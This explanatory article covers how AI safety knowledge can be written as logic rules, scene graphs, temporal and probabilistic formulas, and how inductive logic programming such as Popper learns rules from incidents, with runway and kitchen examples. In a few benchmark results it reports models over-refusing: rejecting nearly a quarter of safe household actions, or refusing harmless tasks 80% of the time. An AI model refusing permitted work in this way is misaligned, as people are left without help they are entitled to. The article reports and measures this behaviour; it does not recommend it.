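# Symbolic representations of learned safety knowledge: how to obtain, check, document, verify and reuse them

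## What a symbolic record of safety knowledge is and why one is wanted

A symbolic record of safety knowledge is a written set of named properties, facts and rules that describes what a trained AI system has learned about telling safe situations from dangerous ones. The trained system, called the source system, is usually a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. Such a network may be very good at spotting two aircraft about to collide on a runway, or a command about to wipe a disk, without giving its owners a readable account of what it has learned.

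Engineers can print every weight in a network, but this doesn't help much, because no single weight holds a recognisable piece of the network's judgement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) attribute this to superposition. A network packs more features into its layers than the layers have dimensions, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things and one concept spreads over many neurons. An engineer can train a probe, a small classifier that detects one kind of information in a layer's activity, and find that the layer carries information about, say, which runway is busy. But as Sawant and Krejčí note, this doesn't show how the network uses the information.

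Correcting one part of a trained network is as hard as reading one. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, which argues for logic as a shared language between people and networks, says that people who find an unwanted property can generally only retrain until they get a better model, and that retraining commonly destroys other things the network had learned. The same paper rejects ordinary prose as the shared language because it is informal and ambiguous. This is slightly too harsh, since most of the world's safety procedures rely on prose, but people can often prove what follows from a rule in logic, which they can't do with a paragraph of English.

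### One runway rule, word by word

Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, had a program learn this rule from aviation incident reports and records of normal airport traffic:

```
collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2).
```

The words before the brackets are predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of given things. For example, `cross_runway` relates an aircraft to a runway. V0, V1 and V2 are variables, which can stand for anything as long as each stands for the same thing throughout the line. The sign `:-` means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". The line means that V0 and V1 are in collision if V1 is landing on runway V2 and V0 is crossing runway V2. The whole line is a rule, a statement that a conclusion holds whenever the listed conditions hold. Wang and colleagues use `collision` to mean a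 potential collision or a loss of separation between aircraft, so the aircraft need not touch.

A fact is a predicate with particular things filled in, asserted as true:

```
landing_runway(flight_b, runway_1).
cross_runway(flight_a, runway_1).
```

With flight_a for V0, flight_b for V1 and runway_1 for V2, both conditions hold, so `collision(flight_a, flight_b)` must hold too. Logicians call this relation entailment. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) defines it using models. A model of a set T of facts and rules is any assignment of true and false to the basic statements that makes every fact and rule in T true. T entails a conclusion c, written T ⊨ c, when c is true in every model of T.

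Reading the rule slowly reveals gaps that are easy to miss. It includes no times or distances. It also doesn't require V0 and V1 to be different aircraft, so if the facts mistakenly listed one flight as both landing on and crossing the same runway, the rule would classify that flight as colliding with itself. Both conditions must also use the same name for the runway. A runway has a different number at each end, so the rule doesn't apply if the two facts use different numbers for the same runway. Other rules in the set include a `same_runway` predicate, presumably to handle such cases, but this one doesn't.

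The absence of a warning can also be misleading. Logic programs usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not established by the facts and rules as false. If nobody recorded flight_a's crossing, the program derives no collision, and its output looks the same as it would for an empty runway.

Exceptions create a different hazard, because an added fact can cancel a warning. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for revising the safety rules of AI agents, gives the example of a rule that flags a destructive file operation unless the target is a temporary file. If the target is recorded as temporary, perhaps by mistake, the rule gives no warning. The runway rule has no "not" in it, so extra facts can add warnings but never remove one.

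### How the record relates to the system

The runway rule can be a whole decision procedure, a working part of one, or a description of a separate network. An auditor can't tell which from the text of the rule alone, and is entitled to conclude quite different things in each case.

Suppose the airport's warning system consists only of the rule set. Staff enter each aircraft's position, and the alarm sounds when these facts and the rules together entail a collision. Anyone who has read the rules has then read the whole model, though the rules may still be bad. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build models that are interpretable from the start, because attempts to explain black boxes after the fact are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm.

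At a real airport, the facts would more plausibly come from a camera feed than from someone typing them in. The feed would go to concept detectors, trained components that each output whether a predicate holds, and the rules would run on that output, so the record would sit on top of learned parts. The auditor could still check that the alarm followed from the facts supplied. To know whether an aircraft really was crossing, the auditor would also have to check the grounding, which is the link between the predicate and what the detector picks up. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) describes a system of this kind, NLProlog. Its proof steps have readable predicate names, but the scoring inside each step compares text embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text) and remains opaque.

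Alternatively, a network raises the alarm by itself, and somebody writes the rule afterwards to describe when it does so. Deleting such a rule doesn't change the alarms, so a rule set of uncertain status can be tested by changing a rule and seeing whether the system behaves differently. With a rule of this kind, the auditor learns about the network only through fidelity, the share of cases in which the record and the network give the same verdict. If fidelity is 98% on a thousand past situations, twenty verdicts differ, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether those are twenty oddities or every crossing at night. Older explanation tools have a similar weakness. LIME, as Sawant and Krejčí describe it, varies the input around a single decision and fits a simple linear model to the results. That model holds only near that decision, and it relates inputs to outputs without describing the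 mechanism in between.

Real systems mix these arrangements. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) distinguishes a log of symbolic steps, which is faithful by construction, from a language model's account of its reasons, which is reconstructed afterward and may not match the model's computation. The paper recommends that audit documents mark which parts are which, and this seems like the minimum a reader should expect.

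### Who wants a record, and for what

An auditor wants a document that can be kept on file and used to answer questions later. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* lists three: why the system carried out an activity at a particular point, what evidence the model used to reach its judgement, and whether the decision satisfied the formal constraints. The auditor can answer the first and third from the rules and their logs. The second concerns the neural part of the system, so rules alone are not enough to answer it.

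A symbolic record appeals to developers because they can trace a wrong verdict to a particular line. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare safety rules with the explanations of a language-model classifier over four scenarios. On a five-point scale, the practitioners rated the rules 4.83 for ease of modification and the classifier 2.73. The gap was smaller for ease of understanding, at 4.97 to 3.45. The practitioners could more or less follow the classifier's explanations, but they weren't confident about how to fix it. The sample was small, and the ratings measure only how easy a fix looked, so they don't show that the fixes would work.

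A verifier wants to prove that a property holds in every case, including untested ones. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) distinguishes requirements that designers build into a network's architecture, requirements that they impose as constraints during learning, and properties that they check after training. It warns that guarantees for neural networks often rest on simplified assumptions or on procedures that need a lot of computation. With rules, the check can be quite short. To prove that every crossing during a landing raises a warning, the verifier assumes the opposite, that some aircraft a crosses a runway on which b is landing and `collision(a,b)` is false. The runway rule then yields `collision(a,b)`, which is a contradiction, so the property holds. A program can do the same for a longer rule set. The proof covers only the record, so if the record describes a separate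 network, that network may still violate the property.

The next team wants text it can reuse. Cropper and Dumančić point out that learned rules are in the same language as the background knowledge a rule learner takes as input, so a later project can simply add them to its own background knowledge. They call this kind of transfer trivial, and copying the text is. But a copied rule that uses `cross_runway` would mean something different at a second airport whose detector counts an aircraft waiting at the runway's edge as `cross_runway`.

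### The 2021 case for logic programs

Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) addressed most of these needs together in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, a paper for the SafeAI workshop at the 2021 AAAI conference. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that searches for logical rules which, together with background knowledge, entail the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. The paper defines a system as safe when its goals are correct, it acts robustly on them, and people have assurance of both. It compares ILP with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on six properties.

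| Property | ILP | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying requirements | Write the requirement in logic and add it to the background knowledge | Mostly soft constraints, through changes to the training objective |
| Robustness to changed input | Renaming predicates or repeating examples makes no difference; negating one example can change everything | Often insensitive to small changes, but vulnerable to adversarial ones |
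| Control over how the learner generalises | Users limit the predicates, argument types and rule length | Users choose the architecture; the preference among solutions is poorly understood |
| Verification | Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice | Hard even for simple properties; exact solvers handled thousands of nodes |
| Editing after training | Add or remove a rule | Little control over exactly what changes |
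| Transparency | People can read the rules and, in principle, each learning step | Needs separate explanation methods |

The ILP column is less favourable than it looks. In systems that tolerate noisy examples, requirements given as examples influence the learned program without binding it, and probabilistic versions can contradict their background knowledge. The robustness entry should worry anyone learning rules from accident reports, since one wrongly labelled incident could in principle produce a different rule set. Leech and colleagues also doubt that anyone could encode human values completely in logic, because they vary so much between people and contexts. For transparency, they cite a study with 16 participants in which access to a learned program let people apply a concept they had been unable to work out themselves, though more complex programs helped less.

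Leech and colleagues proposed using ILP to write specifications for other learners. People often can't state what safe behaviour is, but they can supply examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. ILP turns the examples into candidate rules, which people read, correct and sometimes formally verify. The rules then go to another learning system that accepts logical expressions, such as a graph neural network (a network that works on things and the links between them). Leech and colleagues call this last transfer lossless, and the text does arrive intact. But the transfer still looks like the weak point in the proposal, because they also say that most deep-learning methods treat requirements as soft constraints, so the receiving network may learn to follow a carefully checked rule only most of the time.

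Leech and colleagues acknowledge that ILP's transparency helps only where the data are already symbolic, and that rules may be the wrong tool for many human concepts, which seem to depend on continuous features and on similarity to remembered examples. ILP lagged far behind neural networks on almost all tasks, although they add that the field was tiny, with about 130 listed researchers against about 420 at a single deep-learning laboratory. Hybrids of the two seemed likely to lose most of what made ILP attractive.

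Five years later, the reservation about symbolic data has weakened the most. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract facts from incident reports, and a model that handles both images and text to extract them from airport pictures. Experts still chose the predicates in advance, and human annotators supplied the facts for the final test, so the results are evidence about learning rules from messy material, but hardly any evidence about applying the rules to it.

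The evidence on performance is encouraging but thin. Ma and colleagues used 291 recorded agent sessions to revise rules written by experts. ILP picked out the predicates that separate missed dangers from false alarms, and a fixed set of editing operations rewrote the rules. The revised rules reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, 1 being perfect) of 0.98 for code execution and 0.93 for simulated household robots. A language model given five examples of each kind scored 0.81 and 0.88, but ten examples make for a weak comparison. The robot result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a held-out test, because the counts of missed cases imply that the test included all 52 unsafe sessions in the robot collection. A separate trial that held back 30% of the robot tasks gave 0.84.

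The same work avoids the weakness in the 2021 proposal because it never puts the rules into the agent's weights. The rules act as a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks violations. The drawback is that these rules come from the judgement of experts and annotators, not from what the agent's own model has learned about danger.

The worry about hybrids is still mostly justified. One example is NLProlog's opaque scoring. Another is the reasoning shortcut, which *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* describes as a network learning concepts that satisfy the logic but differ from what people mean by the names. Interpretability research has, however, given rule writers more material. Sawant and Krejčí review sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can interpret. Some of those features might serve as predicates taken from inside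 the source system, if their labels are right.

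## Choosing a form: how relations and rules express a risk assessment

Before people can write a rule about danger, they have to decide what its predicates will describe. The predicates might cover single objects, pairs of objects or events over time. A hazard that fits none of the chosen predicates can't be recorded.

Take a kitchen with a hot pan on a burner and a cloth on the counter. As facts, it looks like this:

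```
on_top(pan, burner).
on_top(cloth, counter).
turned_on(burner).
hot(pan).
flammable(cloth).
```

A scene graph is the same information as a network. The objects are nodes, relations such as `on_top` are the links (edges) between them, and properties such as `hot` are labels on the nodes. If somebody drops the cloth against the pan, `touching(cloth, pan)` replaces `on_top(cloth, counter)`. The list of objects in the room stays the same, and so does the list of their properties. To tell the two scenes apart, a rule needs the relation:

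```
fire_risk(X,Y) :- flammable(X), hot(Y), touching(X,Y).
```

Robots have trouble with this kind of hazard. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on simulated household chores. In 248 tasks the danger came from one object supporting, containing or standing near another. For example, a robot might move a support before dealing with the object on top of it. Another 259 control tasks had safety conditions that didn't involve such relations. The best model safely finished 91% of the control tasks, but the seven models safely finished only 16% to 40% of the relational tasks. They also finished fewer relational tasks overall, safely or not, so part of the drop is because these tasks are harder to finish. Counting only finished tasks removes some of this effect. The share finished safely then falls from about 97%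 on control tasks to 51% on relational tasks for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and from 70% to 55% for GPT-5.4.

A graph can also record objects that a robot no longer sees. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pours water on a plant beside a power strip because the strip has dropped out of the camera's view. The paper's system keeps the strip in a graph. Before each action, a language model checks the graph for hazards and requests a new plan if it finds one. The robot finished 59% of tasks safely with the graph and 21% without it. The scores for each type of hazard move in steps of a sixth or more, so there were probably only a few tasks of each type. This system also has no written rules, so an auditor could read what the graph recorded about the room, but not why the language model classed something as a hazard.

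Whoever designs a graph has to leave most of the scene out, because there are too many relations to write down. Scenes in *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household hazards, contain 96 objects on average, which makes 4,560 pairs, nearly all of them harmless. *GraphPilot* (2025), which supplies traffic graphs to language models for driving, trades detail against prompt length by defining a full graph, one with less detail about the road's structure, and one with only the road users.

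### Scene graphs of driving risk

*Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions* (Yu, Malawade and colleagues, 2020) turns each frame of a lane-change video into a graph. Five relations describe the distance between two road users, including "near" (within 16 feet) and "near collision" (within 4 feet). Eight relations give direction, such as front left, and one places each vehicle in a lane. A neural network then uses the sequence of graphs to classify the clip as risky or safe.

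The graph-based model beat a leading image-based model by 96.4% to 91.2% on a large simulated dataset and by 91.8% to 71.2% on a small one. When Yu and colleagues trained both models in simulation and tested them on real driving, the scores were 87.8% and 70.3%. These results favour relations, but the last one may have another explanation. A graph leaves out paint, lighting and texture, which differ a lot between a simulator and a road, and this may be why the model transferred well. The labels also record how risky a manoeuvre seemed to people, not how often it ends in a crash.

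In *Hazard-Aware Traffic Scene Graph Generation*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2026) put more of the risk assessment into the edges. Each edge specifies a collision mechanism, a side and one of five severity levels. For example, an edge might represent a possible sideswipe from the right that calls for caution. To inform the severity levels, they built a separate graph from US crash investigation files. It has 16,066 nodes and 153,488 edges, and includes who or what contributed to each crash.

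All the hazard edges in their output end at the driver's own car. This suits a display that shows a driver where to look, but it omits the link between a lorry and the cyclist it is about to force into the car's path. *Driver-Specific Risk Recognition in Interactive Driving Scenarios using Graph Representation* (2021) argues for including such links because road users in crowded streets continuously influence one another, and models that treat the surrounding vehicles separately can miss how quickly the risk changes.

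### Exceptions and time

A graph describes a moment, and a risk assessment usually needs more than that. Exceptions are the simplest addition. In CAPSafe, a hazard consists of an action, some objects and the property values that make the action dangerous, such as wiping a burner with a cloth while the burner is hot. There are two natural ways to write this:

```
danger(wipe(C,B)) :- cloth(C), burner(B), hot(B).
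danger(wipe(C,B)) :- cloth(C), burner(B), not cool(B).
```

The `hot` and `not cool` versions of the rule agree whenever somebody has recorded the burner's temperature. If nobody has, the closed-world assumption makes both `hot` and `cool` false, so only the `not cool` version gives a warning. That version is safer, but it will annoy people in any kitchen with poor sensors. An object's name also often omits the property that matters. In an example from *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a robot should move a cup near electronics differently depending on whether the cup contains water.

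Engineers use temporal logic to describe how a system behaves over time. It extends ordinary logic with operators that apply to a run of the system, a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

| Operator | True at step i if | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p is true at every step j ≥ i | No cloth ever touches a hot pan |
| eventually p | p is true at some step j ≥ i | The burner goes off at some point |
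| p until q | q is true at some step j ≥ i, and p is true at every step from i up to but not including j | No food goes on the plate until the plate is clean |

"Eventually" has no deadline. A robot that has left the burner on for a week hasn't yet broken the rule, since it could still turn it off tomorrow, so practical rules include "before the task ends" or a time limit. "Until" has two problems. It requires the plate to become clean at some point, so a robot that never touches the plate can break the rule. A variant called weak until drops this requirement. "Until" also requires nothing after the plate first becomes clean, so the formula is still true if the robot washes the plate, drops it on the floor and then serves food on it.

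Yang and colleagues avoid the last problem by tying each safety condition g to a risky action R(g). If aₖ is the action at step k, their requirement for every k is

(aₖ = R(g)) ⇒ g holds in sₖ₋₁

so the plate has to be clean in the state just before the food goes on it, whatever happened earlier.

### Likelihood and severity

ProbLog, a programming language for uncertain rules, puts a probability in front of each rule:

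```
0.3 :: fire :- cloth_near_burner.
0.2 :: fire :- oil_near_burner.
```

Suppose a cloth and a bottle of oil are both near the burner. The 0.3 means that the cloth rule is active with probability 0.3, independently of whether the oil rule is active. Each combination of active and inactive rules is a possible world. The probability of fire is the total probability of the worlds in which the active rules entail it.

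| Cloth rule | Oil rule | Probability | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | yes |
| active | inactive | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | yes |
| inactive | active | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | yes |
| inactive | inactive | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | no |

The probabilities of the three worlds with a fire add up to 0.44, which is also 1 − 0.7 × 0.8. If a fire has severity 10, the expected harm is 0.44 × 10 = 4.4. The 0.3 is only the chance that this rule produces a fire when there is a cloth near the burner. The overall chance of a fire in that situation can be higher, because other rules can also produce one.

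The calculation depends on the coins being separate, and here they probably aren't, since neither the cloth nor the oil is likely to catch fire if the burner is off. Suppose the burner is on with probability 0.5. To keep each rule's overall probability at 0.3 and 0.2, the rules need probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 when it is on:

```
0.5 :: burner_on.
0.6 :: fire :- burner_on, cloth_near_burner.
0.4 :: fire :- burner_on, oil_near_burner.
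```

The probability of fire is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.38, and the expected harm is 3.8. If someone sees that the burner is on, these rise to 0.76 and 7.6. Someone who knew only the totals 0.3 and 0.2, and not how the two cases overlap, could conclude only that the probability of fire lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

In this example the shared cause makes a fire less likely, but it doubles the chance that both rules are active at once, from 0.06 to 0.12. If 0.3 and 0.2 were instead the failure probabilities of two safeguards, and harm occurred only when both failed, anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by half.

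A hard threshold turns the number into a yes or no. With the threshold set at 0.4, the independent version (0.44) triggers the alarm and the shared-cause version (0.38) doesn't, so whether anyone gets a warning depends on an assumption that few readers would notice. A system that compares each rule with the threshold separately would never trigger the alarm, because 0.3 and 0.2 are both below 0.4.

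In *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning*, Huang, Pan and Ye (2025) use a threshold that catches most dangers but produces mostly false warnings. They score pairs of things in a simulated home by multiplying a danger level (0.25, 0.5 or 1) by closeness, and train a network to detect the dangerous pairs, such as a baby and a kettle. Only about 1% of pairs are dangerous. With a threshold of 0.21, the network finds 91% of the dangerous pairs, but only 29% of its warnings are right. In their illustration, it would flag about 300 of 10,000 pairs, including 90 of the 100 dangerous ones.

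Whether 210 false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If p is the probability of a hazard, a warning makes sense when p times the harm of a miss is greater than (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. A cut-off of 0.21 would therefore suit someone who thinks a miss is a little under four times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that is hard to defend when the hazard is a child next to a knife. The scores probably aren't true probabilities, though, because the training gave extra weight to the rare dangerous pairs. Huang, Pan and Ye chose the cut-off to catch most hazards, which is sensible, but a record that contained only "0.21" would not show that reason.

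Severity scores need similar care. Farag and colleagues had two language models score each hazard from 1 to 10, averaged the scores, and cut the scale at 4, 7 and 8.5 into low, moderate, high and severe. Three judges from their own organisation compared 30 pairs of hazards from different levels, and the majority agreed with the ordering in 93.3% of them. This is decent evidence that the order is right, but calculating expected harm also requires scores proportional to harm, so that 10 is twice as bad as 5, and nobody tested that. The levels also discard information, since hazards scored 4.0 and 6.9 are both moderate, while hazards scored 8.4 and 8.5 are in different levels.

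### Five forms compared

No common form handles all of this well.

| Form | What it expresses | What people can prove | Upkeep | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees and rule lists | Yes-or-no tests on a fixed set of properties, with exceptions as earlier tests | Every path to a verdict; whether any dangerous combination ends in "safe" | Cheap while small; a change near the top affects everything below it | One repeated decision with fixed inputs, such as whether to allow a command |
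| First-order rules | Relations among any number of things, including chains of them | Everything that follows from the rules, for a finite set of objects | Somebody has to define the predicates and limit the search | Hazards that depend on how things are arranged |
| Temporal logic | Order, deadlines and standing prohibitions | Whether every run of a finite model obeys the formula | Somebody has to list the hazards and keep the model up to date | Procedures, interlocks and cleaning up |
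| Ontologies | Kinds of things and the relations between them | What belongs to which kind; whether definitions contradict each other | Teams have to agree on terms and map old data to them | A shared vocabulary across teams and datasets |
| Natural-language principles | Almost anything, including purposes and values | Nothing, until somebody settles the interpretation | Easy to edit, hard to apply consistently | Judgement in new situations; raw material for the other forms |

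Trees and lists run into trouble as soon as the number of objects varies. CAPSafe includes a metal knife on a plate inside a microwave. A tree would need one test for metal in the microwave, another for metal on something in the microwave, and so on for each level. First-order rules can cover every level at once, because a rule can refer to itself:

```
within(X,Y) :- directly_in_or_on(X,Y).
within(X,Y) :- directly_in_or_on(X,Z), within(Z,Y).
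```

A program can learn rules of this sort from examples. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used the ILP system Popper to learn how to build towers of blocks. From towers of two and three blocks, it learned a recursive rule that also worked for four, once they had added a fact about the material for the fourth level. Learning this rule reliably took 166 examples on average, or 50 if they were well chosen, compared with an average of about 40 for each of two simpler rules. People still had to supply the predicates, the list of things to learn and the limits on the search, and Borys and Stepanova warn that Popper may find nothing in a reasonable time if the problem is too big.

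The usual criticism of temporal logic is that somebody has to think of every hazard in advance. Huang, Pan and Ye make this reasonable criticism, but their experiment doesn't test it, because they had written rules for all the hazards in the test. They compared hand-written temporal rules with their trained network as a source of warnings for a language-model planner. On cooking, the most complex task, the planner noticed the danger in 100% of cases with either method, but dealt with it in only 40% of cases with the temporal rules, compared with 95% with the network. Missing rules can't explain this gap. It may come from the form of the warning, since the planner received the network's output as a description of the dangerous pair.

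Ideally, an ontology saves work because a second team can reuse the first team's definitions, but such reuse seems less common than one would hope. *A Tale of Three Words* (Simone, Montaruli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 papers that use knowledge graphs (networks of facts organised by an ontology or something similar) for safety. In the largest group of papers, researchers had developed their own ontology, their own method of extracting facts, or both. Moving a rule between an ontology language and a logic program can also change its results, even if the rule's wording stays the same, because ontology languages usually treat a missing fact as unknown, whereas logic programs treat it as false.

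Principles in ordinary language work only if the reader applies them every time, whether people write them or a program infers them from recorded preferences. Language models are much better at recognising a danger than at avoiding it through a long task. In CAPSafe's test of single actions, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of the unsafe ones but also rejected almost a quarter of the safe ones. When nine models had to plan whole chores in scenes with about 12 hazards each, Gemini 3 Pro produced safe and successful plans 78% of the time, and the other eight did so less than 65% of the time. All nine date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

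### From twenty principles to twenty rules

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these forms. It starts from 20 safety principles in ordinary language, such as preventing fires, and translates them into rules that a program can check against a scene graph while a household robot works.

The graph has a small fixed vocabulary. It includes eight object states (cooked, dusty, frozen, hot, open, stained, turned on and wet) and three relations between objects (inside, on top of and next to). Each object also has tags for its material, function or role in safety, so a rag and a sponge both count as cleaning tools. A rule about cleaning tools also applies to a brush that its writer didn't think of, provided the brush is tagged as a cleaning tool.

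GPT-4o did the translation in three steps. It matched the words of each principle to the vocabulary, so that "flammable" became the tag for flammable things. It worked out which of the robot's actions would turn a harmless state into a dangerous one. Finally, it wrote a verification target, the condition that has to hold for the risk to count as resolved. This took two passes and about an hour of human checking, and produced 14 situational rules, which concern an action the robot is about to take, and 6 temporal rules, which concern a state it mustn't leave behind. Here is one of each:

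| Part of the rule | Food on a dirty surface | Storage left open |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Situational | Temporal |
| Things involved | Any food, and any container or surface | Any storage unit |
| Triggering state | The container or surface is dusty or stained | The unit is open |
| Triggering action | The robot is about to put the food there | None |
| Verification target | Neither dusty nor stained before the robot does so | Not open before the robot ends the task |

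At each step, the robot's planner outputs an action and predicts the next one. If the predicted action is to put a peach on a plate and the graph lists the plate as dusty, a rule triggers and the planner receives advice on how to fix the problem and carry on. If nothing matches, the planner gets no advice, which keeps it from becoming too cautious.

The rules cover about 80% of the 388 risks in IS-Bench, a set of simulated chores, leaving nearly 80 with no rule. A risk counts as covered if at least one rule can apply to it, whether or not the robot avoids it. Sima and colleagues say that the vocabulary is sufficient for these rules, not for safety in general.

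A fixed vocabulary can also make a model worse at finding hazards. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) had seven models report hazards either freely or as a pair of objects plus one of five relations to avoid (for example, cup, laptop, "avoid above"). The fixed format helped GPT-4o, which went from refusing harmless tasks 80% of the time to never refusing them, and from missing 25% of hazards to missing 7.5%. But four of the seven models missed more hazards with the fixed format, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 23.6%.

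On IS-Bench, Sima and colleagues' full system raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-VL-8B finished safely from 18.4% to 48.7%, and GPT-4o's from 35.3% to 66.2%. The rules alone account for a modest part of this, since Qwen3-VL-8B reached 28.1% when it received only the principle behind a triggered rule, with no advice on what to do. In another trial, the researchers kept the rules fixed and let the system revise the advice after practice tasks, and safe completions rose from 20.0% to 42.2%. The storage rule, for example, sets only a deadline, so it permits different advice about when to close the fridge. Early advice was to close it as soon as possible, so the robot opened the fridge, closed it, wiped the plate and had to open the fridge again. Later advice was to close it after taking out the last item.

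The rules include no likelihoods or severities, so an open cupboard counts the same as oil next to a heat source. Like the rules in AutoSpec, they also come from people, not from the model they guard. The program that verifies the robot's behaviour uses the same graph that triggers the rules, so if the model that maintains the graph leaves out the dust on the plate, no rule triggers and the verifier records no failure.

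## Learning rules from incidents and normal operation

Sima and colleagues' household rules began as principles that people had written, but inductive logic programming learns rules from cases. People collect situations that went wrong and situations that didn't, and a program searches for rules that separate the two.

The program needs four inputs. The positive examples, E⁺, are cases where the target predicate holds, such as `collision(a2,a1)`. The negative examples, E⁻, are cases where it doesn't. The background knowledge, B, contains the facts about all the cases, and sometimes general rules too. The last input is a set of limits on what the program may write, which ILP researchers call a language bias. It lists the predicates that rules may use, and it can also cap the number of variables and conditions. The program then looks for a set of rules H such that

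B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and
B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

where ∪ combines the two sets and ⊭ means "does not entail". Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, call H complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second.

Cropper and Dumančić point out that without limits there are infinitely many rule sets to try. Even tight limits leave a great many. With ten predicates of two arguments each and four variables allowed per rule, there are 10 × 4² = 160 possible conditions, and 682,800 ways to choose between one and three of them. The conclusion `collision(_,_)` can take its two variables in 4² = 16 ways, so there are up to 10.9 million rules and about 60 trillion pairs of rules. Many of these are duplicates with the variables renamed, but there are still too many for a program to test one by one.

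### How Popper searches

Cropper and Morel's ILP system, Popper, copes by ruling out whole families of rules after each failure. It repeats three stages:

1. Generate: a general-purpose solver produces the smallest rule set that Popper hasn't yet ruled out. Size is the total number of conclusions and conditions.
2. Test: Popper checks the rule set against the examples, and stops if it is complete and consistent.
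3. Constrain: if the rule set entails a negative example, it is too general, and Popper rules out everything more general. If it misses a positive example, it is too specific, and Popper rules out everything more specific.

Adding a condition to a rule makes the rule more specific, while adding a rule to a set makes the set more general. Popper detects these relationships from the text of the rules alone, using a test called subsumption. One rule subsumes another if its variables can be replaced so that all its parts appear in the other.

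This never discards a solution. If H′ is more general than H, then H′ entails H. So if H and B together entail a false alarm, H′ and B entail it too, and adding rules can't remove it. Similarly, adding conditions can't make a rule set catch an incident it has missed. Smaller rule sets rule out more alternatives, which *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) gives as part of the reason Popper starts with the smallest.

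### One rule from four scenes

These four invented scenes are enough to learn the crossing rule by hand.

| Scene | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 is landing on runway r1; a2 is crossing r1 | Positive: `collision(a2,a1)` |
| 2 | b1 is landing on r2; b2 is crossing r2 and has stopped on it | Positive: `collision(b2,b1)` |
| 3 | c1 is landing on r3; c2 is crossing r4, which is parallel to r3 | Negative: `collision(c2,c1)` |
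| 4 | d1 is landing on r5; d2 is waiting short of r5 | Negative: `collision(d2,d1)` |

Popper requires both aircraft in the conclusion to appear in the conditions. None of the predicates for the conditions relates two aircraft directly, so the shortest possible rule has two conditions. Here is one:

```
collision(X,Y) :- cross_runway(X,R), landing_runway(Y,S).
```

It catches both incidents, but R and S can be different runways, so it also gives a warning in scene 3. It is too general. Popper rules out every set that contains this rule, but keeps the versions with more conditions and the version in which R and S are the same. Another candidate of the same length is

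```
collision(X,Y) :- holding_on_runway(X,R), landing_runway(Y,R).
```

This gives no false alarms, but it misses scene 1, where the crossing aircraft kept moving. It is too specific, so adding a condition is pointless, although the rule could still be useful next to another one. The third candidate fits all four scenes:

```
collision(X,Y) :- cross_runway(X,R), landing_runway(Y,R).
```

Scene 4 made no difference, because none of the three candidates would sound the alarm for it. Scene 3 was the only normal scene that affected the result. Without it, the first candidate would have been a solution, and the alarm would sound whenever one aircraft landed while another crossed any runway. Routine data is most useful when it closely resembles an incident, so the program may learn very little from a million pictures of quiet runways.

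The learned rule also depends heavily on the labels. Suppose a clerk mislabels scene 1 as routine traffic. The third candidate's alarm in scene 1 then counts as false, while the second candidate fits every scene. Popper would return the second, which would let aircraft cross in front of a landing plane as long as they didn't stop.

The original Popper could not handle such errors, but newer methods accept an imperfect fit. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) scores a rule set by the length of the message needed to state the rules and then the examples given those rules, with shorter messages scoring better. Listing a few wrong labels as exceptions takes a shorter message than adding a rule to explain them. In safety work, the same scoring can cause the method to treat a rare but real hazard as an exception instead of learning a rule for it.

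### World2Rules

Wang, Patrikar and Scherer's *World2Rules*, which produced the crossing rule, still requires rules to fit the evidence perfectly, but tries to clean up the evidence first. Near misses like one at New York's JFK airport inspired the project, according to Lindahl's (2026) Carnegie Mellon news article, *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior and Explains Potential Risks*. The team wants to run the rules on predicted aircraft movements, so that controllers get a warning and a reason for it.

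Wang and colleagues use a language model to extract positive examples from US incident and crash reports, combined with data on the airport's layout. A second model extracts negative examples from airport images with the tracks of routine traffic drawn on them. The reports and images don't have to cover the same airports or dates.

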